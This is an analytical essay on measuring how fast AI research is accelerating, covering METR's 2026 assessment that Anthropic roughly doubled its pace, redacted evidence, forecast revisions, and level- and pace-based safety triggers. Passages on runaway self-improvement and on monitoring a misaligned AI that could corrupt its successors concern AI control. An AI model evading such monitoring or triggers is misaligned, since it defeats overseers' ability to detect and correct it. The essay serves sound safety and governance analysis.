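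METR had the same problem with long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months, so the measurement could not have shown whether the model was several months ahead of the trend or behind it. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task in the set took 30.

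*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

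Tasks like these leave room to measure further improvement. But METR would need to run several older models on both the old and new tasks to separate real progress from the effect of changing the tests. Judgement tasks also have no automatic answer key, so people must score them, and a change of scorers could look like a change in the models.

### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but newer data from AI companies suggest that the gap remains.

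Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use with time horizons he extrapolates from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply that the internal horizons were then about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

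Part of this gap could come from tasks that nobody could complete as set, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of real tasks are impossible whatever their length, a model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. METR's formula would put its 94% horizon at about five minutes. That share of impossible tasks could therefore shorten the 80% horizon twelvefold with no change in the model's ability.

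A constant gap would not affect the detection of a change of pace. If real horizons were always a thirty-third of the extrapolated ones, both would double equally often and give the same slope ratio. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this is right, benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as the level of capability.

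Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this, and employees may have changed which tasks they give to AI. If they assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise more slowly than the models' abilities, and so will the measured horizon. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would avoid this problem. Naam's comparison also provides little evidence about Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

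## The 2026 finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed

Anthropic knows more about its own progress than any outsider, and its safety policy requires it to watch for AI speeding up its research. It publishes its conclusions in risk reports, and METR reviews parts of them. Both organisations were looking for an acceleration throughout 2026, so their documents are a good test of whether people notice a change of pace when they are watching for it.

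### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Much of that evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

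METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, so a company watching only for full automation could miss a doubling in pace.

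METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but a method that produces a reassuring result from weak evidence may produce the same result after conditions change. The review also came late, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model.

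In February, METR (2026) reported that its experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers had also become unreliable, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused were probably the developers AI helps most, so the experiment would understate the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

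### Conflicting signs over the summer

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported the same conclusion.

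Other data from that time also suggested a change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity but was still a sign of acceleration. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the figure implied coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. That calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by much less than a factor of two.

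In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

METR also read a private version of the August report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

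Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of 2. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave only the fact that the estimate was below 2. Readers could not tell whether the company believed the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.97, which would call for very different levels of concern.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

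Outside evaluators had previously worked with much less information. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its release in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. According to METR (2026), Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but did not use it or redact anything.

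In October, Anthropic announced different terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR had begun assessing acceleration before that announcement. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to test the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

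METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also disclosed that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, when METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it. METR measured how fast capabilities were advancing, but it therefore could not verify how much of its computing power Anthropic was devoting to safety.

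### What METR found

In METR's assessment, published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. For the benchmark part of the evidence, METR compared the slopes of the AECI, Anthropic's combined capability score, before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the baseline |
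|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, from all the evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them) |

A ratio of 1.9 means that in twelve months, Anthropic made progress that would have taken almost two years at the old pace. In April, Anthropic had calculated a similar ratio of 2.0, with a breakpoint at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. But the April figure depended on a single new model, Mythos Preview. METR had several more models to work with, which gives more confidence in the estimate.

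The 95% interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for the choice of models or of October 2025 as the breakpoint. The wider range, from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fitted the data about equally well.

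The lower figure of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If the cause is tuning, the 1.4 is a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic sped up.

METR's conclusion was about tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other work. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this restriction and states that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

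### Ruling out compute and attributing the rest to AI

Training with more compute makes models better, so faster growth in compute was an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. If every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to the AECI, and compute grows tenfold every few years, the score rises in a straight line. Compute can make that line steeper only by growing faster than before. METR examined Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

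This does not rule out a contribution from one unusually large training run, which would raise the line once without making it steeper. It also concerns training compute, while researchers need separate compute to test new ideas.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now tested far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

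In the AI Futures Project report *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's two estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. That matches taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. The same share would give an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and 2.4 if it were 3 times.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

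### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what they covered. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can see the AECI trend, argue about the lines and draw their own, but they cannot do this for the 80% estimate because METR's reasons for it are largely redacted. Some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and at least one redaction conceals a competing explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's report whose "favored interpretation" was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic had redacted the factor's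 name.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason if faster progress is dangerous, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

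### Whether the warning threshold had been crossed

Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. On the day METR published its assessment, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both judgements can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of research, while the risk depends on what the models can do and how well the company controls them.

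Cotra went further and concluded from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. That same week, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

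Cotra's reading depends partly on the baseline. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI was contributing much, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, it is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 points but only 1.7 times a baseline of 17, so a difference of two points a year in the baseline could change whether the company has crossed the threshold.

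Cotra also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the pace of progress has doubled. Because labour is only one input to progress, reaching that pace would require labour to speed up about four to nine times. Sustaining it requires a larger speed-up as discoveries get harder, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but their figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, so the agreement is weak support.

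If October 2025 is the right breakpoint, METR's finding became public thirteen months after the change. Ho and colleagues had detected a simulated doubling after about three months. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR also had to decide whether the change was real and what had caused it, and progress may have sped up gradually during 2026. But Anthropic had an estimate just below two by August, and the public waited almost three more months to learn how close to two it was.

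### A single jump or a steeper slope

The main dispute about the benchmark data is whether Anthropic's progress became faster or only jumped once, when the company introduced its Mythos models. After a single jump, later models would score above the old trend but improve at the old rate. For a hypothetical score that used to rise by 15 points a year, the table compares the total gain under a single jump of 6 points, a lasting 1.9-fold increase in pace, and a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in pace.

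| Time since the change | Jump only | Steeper slope only | Jump and steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13.5 points | 14.3 points | 18.2 points |
| 1 year | 21.0 points | 28.5 points | 30.5 points |
| 2 years | 36.0 points | 57.0 points | 54.9 points |

At six months, a jump and a steeper slope give almost the same result. The difference is much smaller than the error of three or four points in a model's score, so Anthropic could reasonably describe the change as a single upward shift in June and find the evidence inconclusive in July. After a year, the two results are 7.5 points apart.

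Some of the missing data came from unreleased models. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could first use them, so that it could compare them with models the company later released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change. Adding the recent internal models makes that hard to argue. They raised the estimated slope ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for an earlier Anthropic model.

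The forum user dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. But training models and learning to use a new tool both take time, so access to Mythos could hardly have sped up Anthropic's work immediately. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after employees got an early version of Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay thinks a jump alone can't explain METR's data, and that progress ran at about 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026 before reaching about twice the earlier pace.

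The smaller Opus models' scores have risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both rates cannot continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be training its Opus models on the output of Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. If so, including the Opus models in a trend could overstate the lasting pace.

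Several of these lines are based on a few uncertain scores, and dprkay admits that the whole pattern could be noise. In the table, a slope of 1.9 and a jump with a slope of 1.63 are only about 2 points apart after two years, so the choice between them makes little difference over that period. A jump with no change in slope would be 20 points lower, but the newer models are evidence against that.

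Something other than AI doing research could also make the slope steeper. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by the blogger nostalgebraist, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but they did in late 2025. That change is visible in Epoch's public index as well as in the AECI. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nostalgebraist asks why the same improvement in training, arriving a year later, should not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

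This explanation fits the start of the acceleration well, and METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered then. It leaves more doubt about what is sustaining the pace now, the question METR's 80% refers to. If Anthropic was only catching up with a better training method, its slope should stay at the new level. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the slope should keep getting steeper, and other companies with equally good AI should speed up again. One year of scores is too little to distinguish these possibilities, and most of the evidence METR used to choose between them is redacted.

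### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project made the largest documented revision. It had last published forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version, based on Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. The group uses that term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

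After METR's report, all the forecasters in the group expected this to happen in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest influence on these forecasts and argue for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development.

By extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, the group estimated that the superhuman researcher would arrive in the second half of 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the group kept only runs of its full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. When it also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date was later, because this implied slower growth than those runs usually had.

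The February 2027 date depends on METR's estimate being right. How far a forecaster should move depends on how reliable that estimate is. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7. If METR's finding was five times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, that probability should rise to 17%, and if it was twenty times as likely, to 45%. A result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues are looking for what their model got wrong.

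Others had expected a much smaller change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely, but said that it would mean radically shorter timelines if it proved real. Cotra's estimate of the labour speed-up in November was more than twice that fourfold figure. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

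The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, so he was not simply responding to METR.

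Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast and was surprised that so many people were surprised. People inside the companies had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up, and six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thought anyone who had to revise a forecast heavily in November had given too little weight to those statements. But the insiders had not shared the evidence behind their statements, and earlier internal claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions had turned out to be exaggerated. METR's report gave outsiders a number, a baseline and an interval, though Anthropic had withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

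## Triggers set on a level and triggers set on a pace

Even if people learn that AI progress has doubled in speed, nobody has to act unless a rule requires it. Most rules on AI use *level-based indicators*, which fire when a quantity such as computing power or hacking skill passes a fixed value. A few use *trend-based indicators*, which fire when a quantity changes faster than a stated baseline.

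A level-based indicator is informative when it fires but much less so afterwards, because it stays on as long as the quantity is above the fixed value, whether the danger is growing slowly, quickly or not at all.

### Alerts that stayed on

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). It never set the national level at green or blue. The national level stayed at yellow from early 2004 until the system ended in 2011, and the level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006. Passengers who heard in 2010 that the level was orange could not tell from it whether the threat had recently risen, because the level had been the same for four years.

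In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date. An alert stayed in force past that date only if officials decided to extend it. This prevented warnings from continuing through neglect, but not through routine renewal. In December 2015 the department added a milder notice, the bulletin, for general trends in terrorism. For several years it replaced nearly every expiring bulletin with a new one.

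The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself, in minutes or seconds to midnight. The clock can move in both directions. The *Bulletin* set it at 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and at 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest so far. The seconds don't correspond to any probability, so nobody can work out how much more dangerous 85 seconds is than the previous year's 89. The clock also combines nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI, which can hide a change in any one of them. And the *Bulletin* moves it too rarely to register a short crisis, as in October 1962, when it stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

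### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws on advanced AI often set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, because a company can calculate this before it has tested anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold.

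Such a threshold is still useful after every leading model has passed it, because it determines which companies have legal duties. But regulators can't use it to detect a change in the danger. Raising it helps only for a while. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold ten times higher lasts another 20 months. Models under the threshold also become more capable as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after five years a model just under the threshold can do what would have taken 32 times as much computation at the start.

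AI companies set thresholds on what their models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 comparison by Anterola, Ball, Lafuerza and Grey, cites METR's finding that nine of twelve company safety policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

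On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement was news, but because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, a later model that is far better at hacking will get the same rating.

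Companies can also redefine a threshold when their models reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, "many models already" gave the kind of significant help it described. Anthropic thought the wording did not match the danger it had in mind, and in May it changed the threshold to require that a model be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This may well be an improvement, since a threshold that ordinary models pass is of little use. But a record of official crossings would not show that models had passed the original threshold as written.

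Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own policy, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

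### Three triggers on the pace of progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a trend-based trigger for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Company | Pace required | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI | One year, observed or expected |
| OpenAI | 5 times | 2024 | "Several months" |
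| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed version. The company considers its threshold for automated research met if either a level trigger or a pace trigger is met. The level trigger is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The pace trigger requires overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

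A doubled pace means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in all. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double the pace. Anthropic (2026) made this explicit in April after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

The current wording dates from 8 July 2026 and is harder to satisfy than the previous version, which did not compare progress with the fastest earlier pace and required only that further acceleration be possible. Anthropic explained that it did not want to count cases where AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was constant or slowing. That makes sense for a rule meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. However, Anthropic made the change only weeks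 before it estimated its own speed-up at just below a factor of two, so the timing invites suspicion even if the reason is good.

This version is still in force, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on 2 December. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold in July. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company itself had decided by 10 November, based on the progress it expected, that it had met the threshold.

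Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, but it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to keep logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. The policy requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic clearly leads its rivals, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close rivals can already make such an argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

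Anthropic's original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. That argument has some force, but dropping the promise means that a trigger can fire without slowing development.

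OpenAI's trigger is part of its Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. A model meets it by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist.

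It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the pace trigger when it rewrites its framework. The company described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026 and applied it to Astra in September. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite had begun in August, when Astra was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

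Google DeepMind's trigger calls for a particular level of security once a model has sped up AI development enough. The trigger contains no number, so almost any measurement could be consistent with it. The wording in the table comes from the September 2025 version of the company's policy, which Anterola and colleagues still used when they compared it with the others in July 2026.

### Twice the pace for a year, or five times for three months

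Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five look very different, but they can represent the same amount of extra progress. If progress runs at $m$ times the baseline for a time $T$, then

$$\text{extra progress} = (m - 1)\,T,$$

measured in time at the baseline pace. Twice the pace for twelve months gives $(2-1) \times 12 = 12$ extra months. Five times the pace for three months gives $(5-1) \times 3 = 12$ as well. The equivalence holds whether capability grows by a fixed number of points a year or by a fixed percentage, as Anterola and colleagues show. It depends on both companies having the same baseline and on "several months" meaning three. If it means six, OpenAI's trigger requires two extra years of progress.

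The triggers are not interchangeable, even when the extra progress is equal. A company that stays at double its old pace for three years gains three extra years of progress without ever coming near five times its old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the old pace, which adds nearly eleven extra months of progress in a year. That is almost as much as OpenAI's trigger requires in total, but the trigger would not fire because the pace is well below five times the old one.

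A rule could instead fire whenever a company had accumulated one extra year of progress, at whatever speed. This would take just over 13 months at 1.9 times the baseline and three months at five times. Like CUSUM, the rule would need an allowance for small errors. Without one, a baseline set 10% too low would cause a false alarm after about ten years of steady progress.

### The proposal for a common trigger

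Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard that outsiders could check and all three companies could accept. They propose a trigger that fires when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They took the factor of five from OpenAI because reaching it requires more advanced AI than the other two companies' triggers do, so a company that accepted either of those should accept this one too.

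The calculation uses a capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and only models that beat all the company's earlier ones. Let $C_n$ be the score of the newest of these models and $t_n$ its release date. The pace since the model $k$ places earlier is

$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}},$$

and the trigger fires if

$$\frac{r_{n,k}}{r_0} \geq 5 \quad \text{and} \quad t_n - t_{n-k} \geq 3 \text{ months}.$$

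The baseline $r_0$ is the slope of the company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, so a gradual acceleration cannot raise it. The three-month window keeps two releases in quick succession from setting off the trigger by themselves. When a company releases models more often than that, the calculation goes back far enough to cover three months.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, whose score they read as 161 from a chart. The previous frontier model, Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, so they go back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. The recent pace is therefore

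$$\frac{161 - 145}{134} \times 365 \approx 43.6 \text{ points a year}.$$

For the baseline they use the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

$$\frac{138 - 122}{357} \times 365 \approx 16.4 \text{ points a year}.$$

The ratio is 2.66, so the trigger does not fire. If we ignore the three-month rule and measure from Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.29, which is also too low. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach a ratio of five.

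This result is fairly robust. If each score has a 95% margin of 3.3 points either way, as Mythos Preview's did when Anthropic recalculated it, the ratio could be from about 1.9 to 3.4. The same uncertainty would make it hard to say whether the pace had doubled, and it helps explain why a short window needs a high trigger. With errors of this size and no change in the true pace, a ratio measured over three months would exceed two about 4% of the time but would almost never reach five.

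A trigger that raises so few false alarms also misses large changes. It would not have fired for Mythos Preview or for the doubling that METR later found. Anterola and colleagues present it as a minimum, leaving companies free to adopt stricter triggers. It is reasonable as a minimum, but a regulator who relied on it alone would have had no warning of anything that has happened so far.

### Early warnings tied to a pause

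An earlier proposal, Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), has a lower trigger and a much stronger response. It starts from the level of acceleration it treats as very dangerous, at which AI makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress means better algorithms, data and tools, and excludes gains from buying more chips. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every twelve months, at triple the pace it would halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year.

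The note proposes two early warning signs. One is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to set it off. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough. The other sign is a test of whether AI can do many research tasks by itself, included in case acceleration comes too suddenly for the pace measurement to catch it. For example, a company might argue that a model that fails at least half of ten such tasks could not speed up research dramatically.

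If either sign appears, the company should pause development unless it already has strong protections. These include security good enough to stop a state from stealing its models, monitoring that prevents a misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions. If progress has doubled for an unknown reason, the company should pause at least temporarily while it finds out why.

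Forethought's margin between two and three times the baseline pace gives less warning than it seems to. If the pace of software progress starts to rise and doubles every year, then by the time a company has made three years' progress in 18 months, its current pace is about 3.2 times the baseline. It passed the danger point, three times the baseline, a month earlier. With the six-month window, the warning comes when the pace is about 2.4 times the baseline, some four months before the danger point. Even that leaves little time to build protections that don't yet exist. The 18-month window gives useful notice only if the pace rises more slowly. If it doubles every two years, the warning comes about five months before the danger point.

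### Weaknesses of pace triggers

A measured pace describes the past, and the arithmetic for Forethought's proposal is one example of this general problem. A company built its newest model before that model could help with research, so the next period may be faster than the last. Anterola and colleagues accept this but say it makes their trigger conservative, since a company that has crossed it is probably already moving faster than the measurement shows. That is a good reason for companies to accept the trigger as a minimum, but it doesn't help anyone who needs advance warning.

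Anthropic's rule avoids the delay by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. In November, this let the company report a crossing before it judged that any released model had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a score, and a company that wanted to avoid a crossing could lower its forecast.

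A company could also change its measured pace by choosing when to release a model. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another three months, the same 16 points would have covered 225 days and the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.6, even though its researchers could have used the model throughout. Anterola and colleagues therefore prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest outside audits where a company does not publish that date. METR could use such dates for Anthropic only because it had access.

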